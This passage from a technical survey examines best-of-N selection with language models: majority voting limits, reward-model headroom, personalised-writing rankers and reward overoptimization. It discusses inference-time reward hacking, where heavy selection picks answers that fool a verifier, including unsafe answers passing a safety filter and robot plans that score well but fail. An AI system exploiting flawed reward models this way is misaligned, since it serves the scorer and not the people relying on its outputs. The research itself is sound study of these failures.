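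Bay and Yearick measured the limit of voting on a published set of solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. A single solution was right about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, reached 88%. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the cases where voting succeeded, it did so because the wrong answers were scattered. In Brown and colleagues' own records for GSM8K, voting over the 8B model's solutions levelled off at 87%, while coverage reached 100%.

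Stronger models haven't removed the gap. In the experiment by Hariri and colleagues with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, voting recovered only 17% of the headroom.

This ceiling doesn't apply to reward models, which can choose an answer that appears only once in the pool. The ceiling depends on the generator as much as on the selector, so training that made the correct answer the most common one would raise it without changing the voting rule.

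### Writing in one person's style

Ma and colleagues tested this view on tasks that have no single right answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 candidates for each prompt in nine datasets. Three datasets contained short writing tasks (news headlines, titles of scholarly papers and rephrased tweets), three contained personal questions that called for long answers, and three contained requests to explain why something on Amazon, Yelp or Google would suit a particular user. Each prompt included examples from the user's history or a summary of it.

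The grader was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a candidate and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The reference was normally the user's own text, but for the long questions it was an answer that an existing benchmark supplies for each user. Four general-purpose reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored the same candidates and were given the same prompts, including the user's history. One was ArmoRM, the model Brown and colleagues had used.

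With oracle selection, ROUGE-L kept rising up to 64 candidates on all nine datasets. The reward models recovered little of this gain:

| Dataset | Headroom recovered by the best reward model | Within-pool correlation of ROUGE-L and BLEU | Pools where ROUGE-L and BLEU choose the same candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 4% | 0.53 | 31% |
| Paper titles | 2% | 0.52 | 31% |
| Tweets | 8% | 0.61 | 37% |
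| Long answers: arts | −5% | 0.39 | 17% |
| Long answers: lifestyle | −5% | 0.42 | 12% |
| Long answers: society | 0% | 0.43 | 18% |
| Amazon explanations | 23% | 0.64 | 28% |
| Yelp explanations | 6% | 0.40 | 17% |
| Google explanations | 11% | 0.38 | 19% |

These recovery figures overstate how well the reward models did, because Ma and colleagues picked the best of the four after seeing the results. Individual models sometimes lowered scores. On paper titles, ROUGE-L fell by 0.038 as the number of candidates given to InternLM2's reward model rose from 1 to 64. The results for long answers are the least certain, since each of those datasets had only 77 to 108 test prompts.

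Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to what the reward models learned from general preference data. People who compare chatbot answers favor clarity and helpfulness, but nearly all 64 candidates are clear and on topic. Their ROUGE-L scores differ because of wording and style, which general preference data provides little information about. Zhang and He found similarly weak selection on such tasks with reward models trained to predict ROUGE.

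### How much of the headroom is luck

A user could have written many headlines for the same article, and the dataset contains only one. A candidate may score well because it suits the user, or because it happens to share words with the headline the user wrote. Oracle selection favors candidates of both kinds, so some of the headroom comes from chance word overlap.

The formula for the gain from selection shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a candidate's grader score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let $R$ be the share of the score's variance within a pool that comes from true quality. With $\sigma$ and $M_N$ as in that formula:

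- Oracle selection raises the grader's score by $\sigma M_N$ but raises true quality by only $R\sigma M_N$.
- A perfect judge of true quality would raise the grader's score by $\sqrt{R}\,\sigma M_N$, and would therefore seem to recover only $\sqrt{R}$ of the headroom.

If half the variance is noise, half of the oracle's apparent improvement is not real, and a perfect judge would recover 71% of the headroom. If all of it is noise, every candidate is equally good, yet the oracle's score still rises as candidates are added. An oracle curve that climbs steadily to $N=64$ is therefore weak evidence that the pool contains better texts.

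ROUGE-L and BLEU both count words shared with the same reference, but they ranked the same candidate first in only 12% to 37% of pools, and their within-pool correlation was between 0.38 and 0.64 (the two right-hand columns of the table). By the formula, a selector that scored candidates with BLEU against the user's own text would recover only about 38% to 64% of the ROUGE-L headroom. A deployed selector can't read that text, so it's unreasonable to expect one to recover close to 100%.

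The reward models did badly even by this lower standard. On every dataset, the best of them recovered less than two-fifths of what BLEU would be expected to recover. The objection makes the possible gain smaller than Ma and colleagues describe, but their finding that general reward models miss most of it still holds.

### A small ranker trained on candidate pools

Training a selector for the task provides better evidence that the headroom is partly real. Pure luck can't be predicted, so any gain a trained selector makes on new prompts must come from something predictable in the candidates.

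Ma and colleagues built a very small ranker to score candidate answers. A language model represents the text it reads or writes as lists of numbers called hidden states. The ranker takes three of these from the model that wrote the candidates, one each for the request, the user's history and the candidate being scored. It computes the score from them with a simple neural network of 2.8 million parameters.

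To train it, they generated 64 candidates for each training prompt and computed each candidate's ROUGE-L against the reference. They rescaled these scores within each pool to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted the network to predict the rescaled scores. The rescaling removes differences between easy and hard prompts, so the network learns only to tell apart candidates for the same prompt.

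The ranker beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets, outscoring the best of them by 0.010 to 0.048 ROUGE-L. Its size made little difference, as versions with 1 million to 30 million parameters scored within 0.006 of each other on every dataset. The training objective also mattered little, as scores across six alternatives differed by at most 0.012.

For a harder comparison, Ma and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models, on candidate pools labelled in the same way. It recovered 22% to 70% of the headroom, depending on the dataset, against 12% to 66% for the 30-million-parameter ranker. The ranker achieved 45% to 94% of the larger model's gain in about one ten-thousandth of the scoring time. The same reward model had recovered very little before this training, so it had failed largely because what it had learned didn't match what the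 grader measured.

A selector trained on ROUGE-L may learn only that metric's quirks. To test this, Ma and colleagues regraded the selected texts with BLEU, which they hadn't used in training. The ranker's choices again scored highest on all nine datasets, beating the best reward model's by 20% to 64% on the three explanation tasks and by 4% on tweets. Since the two metrics often rank different candidates first, the ranker must have learned more than ROUGE-L's quirks. It may still have learned only to match words in general, because both metrics measure overlap with the same text. They ran no human study, so it's unknown whether users would prefer the ranker's choices.

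One of their checks also raises doubts about the claim that the ranker finds what suits each user. When they gave the trained selectors another user's history or fitted settings on the explanation tasks, the ROUGE-L of the selected texts changed by at most 0.0008. Ma and colleagues explain that the generator had already read the user's profile, so the candidates were personalized before selection. But a selector that does equally well with the wrong user's history is probably relying on features that most references in the dataset share, such as their length or typical phrasing. General reward models would miss those features too, and a developer might get some of the same benefit by describing the expected format in the prompt.

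The tweet task gives another reason to be cautious about the size of the headroom. Ma and colleagues also used the ranker to steer the generator's word choices as it wrote a single text, taking the top-scoring word at each step instead of sampling. That text scored 0.426, better than the 0.412 from using the ranker to choose among 64 random samples. Changing the strength of the steering had little effect, so the improvement may come mostly from not sampling randomly. If so, part of the headroom on tweets is quality lost by sampling at a high temperature. On news headlines, however, the steered text did worse than a single random sample.

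### Professional work and everyday questions

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters, the news and legal-information company, built by further training the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers compared several ways of using extra inference compute on open-ended tasks, all at the same token budget. The best candidate in the pool kept improving as the pool grew, but the reward models' scores correlated only weakly with quality. Selection by reward model recovered about 15% of the headroom, which is what the formula would give for a correlation of about 0.15.

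Fusion, in which a language model writes a new answer based on several candidates, did better, recovering about 40%. This result suggests that the pool contains useful material, but it isn't quite evidence that the pool contains a good answer. Unlike even a perfect selector, fusion can combine the correct parts of several flawed answers, and it gives the model another attempt at the problem.

In the version Chen and colleagues adopted, the model writes three candidates and then fuses them. This raised Thomson's scores by 1.42 to 8.77 percentage points across eight benchmarks, with the largest gain on tax questions. When they doubled the budget from four model calls to eight, scores stayed flat or fell on four of the five benchmark families they tested. They conclude that the model fails to use the extra candidates. It's also possible that the extra candidates contained little that the first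 three lacked.

Their comparison with the original model, Qwen3.5-397B, shows how much a better generator can still add. Averaged over four benchmark families, the original model scored 71.2% with fusion, while Thomson scored 71.9% with a single answer, at about a quarter of the inference cost. Fusion added 6.1 points to the original model and 2.0 to Thomson. Training may have worked partly by making good answers that were already in the original model's pools more common. If so, the view is right about where the good answers were, but changing the generator was the cheapest way to get them.

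For small models and everyday questions, the pool may not contain answers much better than the rest. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. A separate network grouped the answers by meaning, and the program returned the most central answer in the largest group. On 200 MATH problems, they grouped the final answers instead, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended prompts such as "Should I buy a horse?", the largest gain for any model was 0.30 points on a 10-point scale, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

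The candidates were too alike for voting to help. In samples of eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the largest group typically contained 97% of the answers. The figure was 38% for the same model before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but also worse. At a temperature of 1.5, voting scored 0.64 points below a single answer at the normal temperature.

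Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the samples, not the selector, limit performance. But all the selectors they tested were based on agreement, except one that returned the longest answer and did no better than a single sample. Selectors based on agreement pick the most typical answer, so they would pass over an unusually good one. Answers with the same general meaning can also differ in accuracy or clarity. Ahmed and Elafifi didn't use the judge for oracle selection, so it is unknown how much a perfect selector could improve the results.

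Still, their result casts doubt on some of the headroom that Ma and colleagues found in long answers from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. ROUGE-L gives different scores to answers that say the same thing in different words, so its oracle curve would rise as more answers are sampled even if they were all equally useful. Having human readers pick the best answer from each pool would help show how much of the headroom is real.

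### When the pool runs out of good answers

As selectors improve, the generator increasingly limits performance. Among the issues that Sunkaraneni and colleagues' main system failed to fix, 89% had no correct patch in the pool, so a perfect selector could have helped with only the other 11%. Doubling the pool from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage, the share of issues with at least one correct patch in the pool, only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

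Drawing more samples from the same source may never add a correct answer that the pool lacks. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports that accuracy stops rising at large sample counts and that some hard questions remain unsolved no matter how many solutions the model writes. The model solved different subsets of the problems at different temperatures, so spreading the samples over several temperatures can produce correct answers that a larger pool at one temperature misses.

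*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives a similar account of a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, so a program can test a proposed rule before using it. With that check, generating more varied ideas at the start appeared to help more than adding samples later, when the system turns those ideas into a rule.

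## The view that heavy selection on a learned reward does harm

A larger pool contains more good answers, but also more bad answers that the reward model rates too highly. On this view, selection eventually favors the overrated answers, so past some pool size each extra candidate makes the returned answer worse on average, rather than just failing to improve it. Researchers at OpenAI reported this decline in 2021, and others have since found it with newer language models, safety filters and robots, though not in every setting they tried.

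### The winner's curse

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply the winner's curse from economics to best-of-N. When many bidders each estimate the value of the same item, the highest estimate is usually too high, so the bidder who made it overpays. Similarly, the top-scoring candidate often wins partly because the reward model overestimated it, and this overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates.

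Noise in a reward model's scores inflates the apparent gain from selection, just as noise in a grader's scores inflates headroom. For normally distributed quality and noise, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average amount by which the top score exaggerates the winner's advantage, a result it traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler on the "optimizer's curse":

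$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma_S M_N$$

Here $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores within a pool, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and $M_N$ is defined as in the correlation formula. The exaggeration grows with the size of the pool, but the true gain, $h^2\sigma_S M_N$, grows in the same proportion.

The winner's curse alone therefore makes the score misleading without making the answer worse. Quality falls only if, near the top of the range, large errors become the main reason for a high score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give an example with two kinds of candidate. Good candidates make up 39 in every 40. They have a true quality of 0.8, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The remaining candidates have a true quality of only 0.2,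 but the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. One can work out from these numbers who gets the high scores:

| Reward-model score | Share of candidates scoring this high | Bad candidates among them | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Above 1.0 | 16% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Above 1.2 | 2.6% | 15% | 0.71 |
| Above 1.4 | 0.42% | 69% | 0.39 |
| Above 1.6 | 0.20% | 98% | 0.21 |

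With five candidates, the top score is typically about 1.0, and the winner is almost certainly good. With a thousand, the top score usually exceeds 1.6, which a good candidate hardly ever reaches. In Wachi and colleagues' simulation, which also included candidates that a filter always rejected, the true quality of the selected candidate fell from about 0.786 with one sample to 0.200 with 8,192. When they gave the bad candidates the same small errors as the good ones, bad candidates no longer won by the time there were 32 samples.

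Whether quality falls or levels off thus depends on the errors. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality never fell when errors were normally distributed, but it did when extreme errors were much more likely. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that quality can also fall with normally distributed scores if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough. Khalaf and colleagues call the pool size at which quality peaks the hacking threshold. Despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", their main theorem also allows quality to keep rising as the pool grows.

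### Two early measurements at OpenAI

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the GSM8K benchmark and an early form of best-of-N for mathematics. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution reached the correct final answer. For each test problem, they selected the solution that the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

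With 100 solutions per problem, this system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that wrote a single solution. Accuracy kept improving up to 400 solutions and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that, in a very large pool, the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" outweighs the benefit of searching further. Such solutions can arise by chance. If one wrong solution in a thousand has features that raise the verifier's score, a large enough pool will contain one.

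They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which makes this explanation more plausible. The result led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse rules of thumb. They also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among several of the top-rated solutions, so that a single overrated solution couldn't decide it. Voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 with 3,200.

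The fall was a small part of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. A smaller model then selected among answers from a version of GPT-3, and the gold model scored the answers it selected.

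To measure how hard a given $N$ selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the answers that best-of-N returns with single samples. Give each possible answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, according to the share of answers that score below it. For a single sample, every rank is equally likely. The best of $N$ has a rank below $u$ only if all $N$ candidates do, which happens with probability $u^N$, so the density of the pick's rank is $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the picks:

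$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats for 4 candidates, 3.2 for 64, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Neither the reward model nor the quality of the answers appears in the formula, so it describes only the amount of selection.

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward followed a simple curve in the square root of the divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

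$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$R$ is the gain over a single sample, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers fitted to each reward model. For large $N$, $d$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so the term $\alpha d$ resembles the steady gain in the correlation formula. The term $-\beta d^2$ causes the fall. Gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using pools of up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still fit well. This test makes the curve better evidence than one fitted after seeing all the data.

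They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself. Heavy selection then picks answers so long that extra length no longer helps. As they made the reward model larger, $\beta$ decreased smoothly, and larger reward models reached higher gold rewards overall. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller generator's.

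The curve also implies that best-of-N loses its gains slowly after the peak. If the gain peaked at 64 candidates, 1,000 candidates would still give 87% of the peak gain, and performance would not fall back to that of a single sample until about 890,000. A developer who somewhat overshoots the best $N$ would therefore mostly waste compute.

Gao and colleagues also show which answers their 12-million-parameter reward model picked for a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 candidates it picked "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge but had a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The curve is an average over many questions, and the gold reward for a single prompt can go up and down several times as the number of candidates grows.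 The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it isn't a perfect judge of quality. Because the smaller models were trained on its choices, the experiment leaves out any difference between those choices and what people want, and the fall could be larger with human graders.

### How much damage a small average error can do

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how badly best-of-N can do with a reward model of known accuracy. Let $\pi$ be the base model that writes the answers, $r^*$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model's estimate. They measure accuracy by the average squared error over the base model's answers to a prompt:

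$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

Best-of-N draws $N$ samples, so it is at most $N$ times as likely to return any particular answer as a single sample is. The average squared error on the returned answer is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one answer in 400 is worthless but gets a perfect score. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, and none of those is perfect. Then $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05, and a single sample has a 0.25% chance of being worthless. With 400 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worthless, and selecting the highest-scoring candidate then always returns a worthless answer. Developers usually measure average accuracy, which would hardly reveal the problem.

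The analysis also needs a measure of how easily the base model produces good answers. Huang and colleagues compare it with a hypothetical model $\pi^*$ that gives answers as good as one hopes to get, and define a coverage coefficient:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If one in 20 of the base model's answers is good, and $\pi^*$ gives only those answers in the same proportions, then $C$ is 20. A high coefficient thus means that good answers are rare. (It differs from coverage in the sense of pass@N, where higher is better.) Once the pool is large enough relative to $C$, best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most roughly

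$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constant factors. The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because the reward model has more chances to make a serious mistake. The best $N$ balances them, and the shortfall is then about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

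No method that relies on the same reward model can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth would cut this limit to an eighth, but would cut the guaranteed bound on best-of-N's shortfall only to a quarter. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N does as badly as its bound allows, so a better proof could not tighten the bound. For any $N$ above a small minimum, they also construct a case with a shortfall of about $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

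These worst cases show that harm is possible but not how common it is. The constructions place the reward model's errors on rare answers that will appear in large pools, and real errors may fall where they do less harm. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ also comes close to the theoretical limit under the stricter condition that $\pi^*$ makes no answer much more likely than the base model does.

### A cap on how far selection can go

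Huang and colleagues' alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, limits how strongly any answer's score can raise its chance of selection. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Give answer $i$ a weight of $w_i=\max\big(0,(\hat r_i-\lambda)/\beta\big)$, choosing the cutoff $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through $N$ answers in random order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

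The setting $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' curve) controls how cautious the method is. If four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.33 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The method selects in proportion to these weights, so it returns the top candidate about 58% of the time, the second about 33% and the third about 8%. Best-of-N would always return the top one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the method can make an answer at most $1+1/\beta$ times as likely as it is in a single sample, or six times in this example. The limit for best-of-N is $N$ times, which is why its potential error keeps growing as the pool grows.

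With the right $\beta$, the method matches the theoretical limit of about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Its performance can still fall as $N$ grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The proof assumes independent samples, rewards within a known range and a small average squared error. The right $\beta$ is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but a developer normally knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$ and would need some graded answers to tune $\beta$.

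Huang and colleagues tested both methods on pools drawn from 20,000 answers per prompt. On GSM8K with OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose at first and then fell for several base models. The accuracy of the pessimistic method, with a tuned $\beta$, kept improving. They also compared the methods across four reward models at a fixed budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry questions in a multiple-choice benchmark.

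| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

Even with 8,192 candidates, best-of-N did worse than a single answer in only two of the twelve combinations, both with the smallest reward model. The drop on MMLU was about as large as the margin of error, so only the drop on GSM8K is clear. The other ten combinations may have scored higher at a smaller $N$, but these figures can't show whether they did.

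The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each combination but kept best-of-N at the maximum pool size. They suspect that the methods performed so similarly because each answer was either right or wrong, which satisfies the stricter condition for best-of-N. Later papers propose other fixes, including a different form of pessimism in *From Curiosity to Caution*.

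### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Many deployed systems first discard answers that a safety model classifies as harmful, then return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Wachi and colleagues tested whether larger pools of answers make these systems less safe. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the rest. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then checked whether the returned answer was safe.

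According to HarmBench, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe with one sample and 13.4% with 256 samples. In 11.7% of cases, Beaver scored an unsafe answer above a safe one that had also passed the filter. Every answer that passed the filter was unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. GPT-5 mini also graded the returned answers for safety and helpfulness together, and its grades went down as Beaver's scores went up.

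The result depended on the reward model. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with Skywork-Reward-V2 but kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels, the unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as the pool grew to 256. Skywork gave its highest scores mostly to safe answers, while Beaver more often gave its highest scores to unsafe ones. With Skywork, a pessimistic selector modelled on Huang and colleagues' method had an unsafe share of 8.7%, worse than plain best-of-N, because it limited the influence of a reward model that was ranking the answers well.

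With a different safety filter and Beaver as the reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so this is weaker support for the view. All the prompts were adversarial, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary requests. A classifier assigned the safety labels, and it may have mislabeled some safe answers as unsafe.

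### Robots that choose among possible actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements, in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They tested π0.5 on 60 simulated tasks, such as handing over a can of soda without touching a person's hand. Every few steps, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the one with the highest score.

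The verifier in this study was a physics simulator, not a learned reward model. Khattar and colleagues introduced one of three errors into the simulator: noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. This let them compare each score with the one from an accurate simulator. They ran each task ten times for every setting.

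Averaged over all tasks and the three errors, performance improved with more candidates, but less than with an accurate verifier. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with the accurate verifier. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5%. The flawed verifiers therefore achieved about half of the accurate verifier's gain in safe completion and a fifth of its reduction in violations.

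Performance did fall on some tasks. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with the over-responsive arm, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18%. For the soda can, with noisy positions, completion dropped from 5 runs out of 10 with 5 candidates to 1 out of 10 with 75. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge choosing these examples after seeing the results. With 60 tasks, three errors and small samples, some large drops would occur by chance. However, when they increased the number of runs per task to 18, safe completion in the human-safety tasks still fell, from 77% to 64%.

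A further analysis of the 40 easier tasks gives better evidence of the winner's curse. Khattar and colleagues counted how often the selected action was unsafe although the verifier had predicted no violation. With noisy positions, they reused the same decisions for every pool size and considered only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of these unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Applying the verifier's safety predictions more strictly couldn't have prevented them, because the predictions were wrong.

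In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found much larger losses with reward models trained on preferences. Their robots, also simulated, started from a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. At each step, a planner generated 256 plans by varying that policy's next 20 actions, scored them with the reward model, and executed the first action of their weighted average. In "gentle" search, many plans contribute to the average, while in "hard" search nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, which makes it close to best-of-256.

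One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true scores. When the researcher preferred one clip, the preference matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. With a reward model trained on these comparisons, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under the gentlest search and in none under hard search. Without search, the imitation policy opened it in all 10 runs. Across the experiments, hard search reduced the true score by up to 76%, although the reward models still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons correctly.

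The reward model caused only some of the harm in these experiments. On a simulated one-legged hopper, hard search lowered the score from 575 to 396 even when the planner used the true reward, because looking 20 steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid later falls. More comparisons sometimes solved the problem. With 2,000 computer-generated comparisons, hard search raised the score on the drawer task from 899 to 948. With the same number on a plate-sliding task, hard search scored 319, compared with 977 for gentle search.

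A robot also repeats the selection at every step, so one overrated plan can take it into situations that the reward model's training data didn't cover. A chatbot that selects once per prompt doesn't have this problem, so the size of the losses may not carry over to text. But the harm began with only 16 candidates when Bakshi and Bose used ordinary best-of-N with a verifier trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons. At that number and above, the selected actions did worse than a single noisy action.

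## The view that learned reward models are good enough

Much of the harm described in the previous section came from very large pools, weak reward models or planners that repeat the selection at every step. The opposing view is that an ordinary reward model is good enough if the developer chooses N carefully, and that a more complicated selector adds little. This view is supported by theoretical work from Sriraman and Block and by large experimental comparisons of reward models, all with 16 candidates.

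### Win rate instead of average reward

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can fall well short of what another method could achieve with the same reward model. Sriraman and Block argue that this verdict depends on grading by expected (average) true reward. Because people usually supply only comparisons, they grade by win rate instead, with the base model as the opponent. Let $\pi$ be the system under evaluation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base model and $r^*$ a true reward that puts the answers to a prompt in order. The win rate is

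$$R(\pi)=P\big(r^*(y)>r^*(y')\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(r^*(y)=r^*(y')\big),\qquad y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

A single sample from the base model has a win rate of 50%. With a perfect reward model and no ties, best-of-N has a win rate of $N/(N+1)$, because the rival answer has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being the best of the $N+1$ draws. The win rate is then 80% for 4 candidates, 94% for 16 and 98% for 64. A reward model with a within-pool correlation of 0.5 would reach about 74% with 16 candidates if the scores were jointly normal.

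*Preference learning made easy* (2025) independently supports this choice by proving that some form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. Average reward is equivalent to win rate only if the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

Sriraman and Block also measure the reward model's accuracy by its pairwise error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is the share of pairs of base-model answers that it puts in the wrong order. (A pair counts as half an error if the two answers tie in the reward model's scores or in true reward, but not both.) Doubling every score changes the squared error that Huang and colleagues used, but not the pairwise error or the candidate that best-of-N picks.

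### What tuned best-of-N guarantees

As in Huang and colleagues' analysis, the theorems compare best-of-N with an ideal model $\pi^*$. The distance between $\pi^*$ and the base model is

$$\mathcal{E}_M=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-M\right)_+\right]$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If $\pi^*$ gives only the best 5% of the base model's answers, in the same proportions, it makes each of them 20 times as likely. The distance is then 0.5 at $M=10$ and zero at $M=20$.

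For any $N$, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})+\mathcal{E}_{N/\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Replace $\pi^*$ with the closest model that makes no answer more than $M$ times as likely as the base model does. This costs at most $\mathcal{E}_M$ in win rate. Judging that model by the reward model instead of the true reward costs at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ more.
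2. Imitate the capped model by accepting or rejecting candidates from a pool of $N$. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with $N/M$. Best-of-N does at least as well by the reward model's standard, since it returns the top-scoring candidate from the same pool.
3. Switch back to the true reward. Best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as the base model does, so it can multiply the pairwise error by at most $N$.

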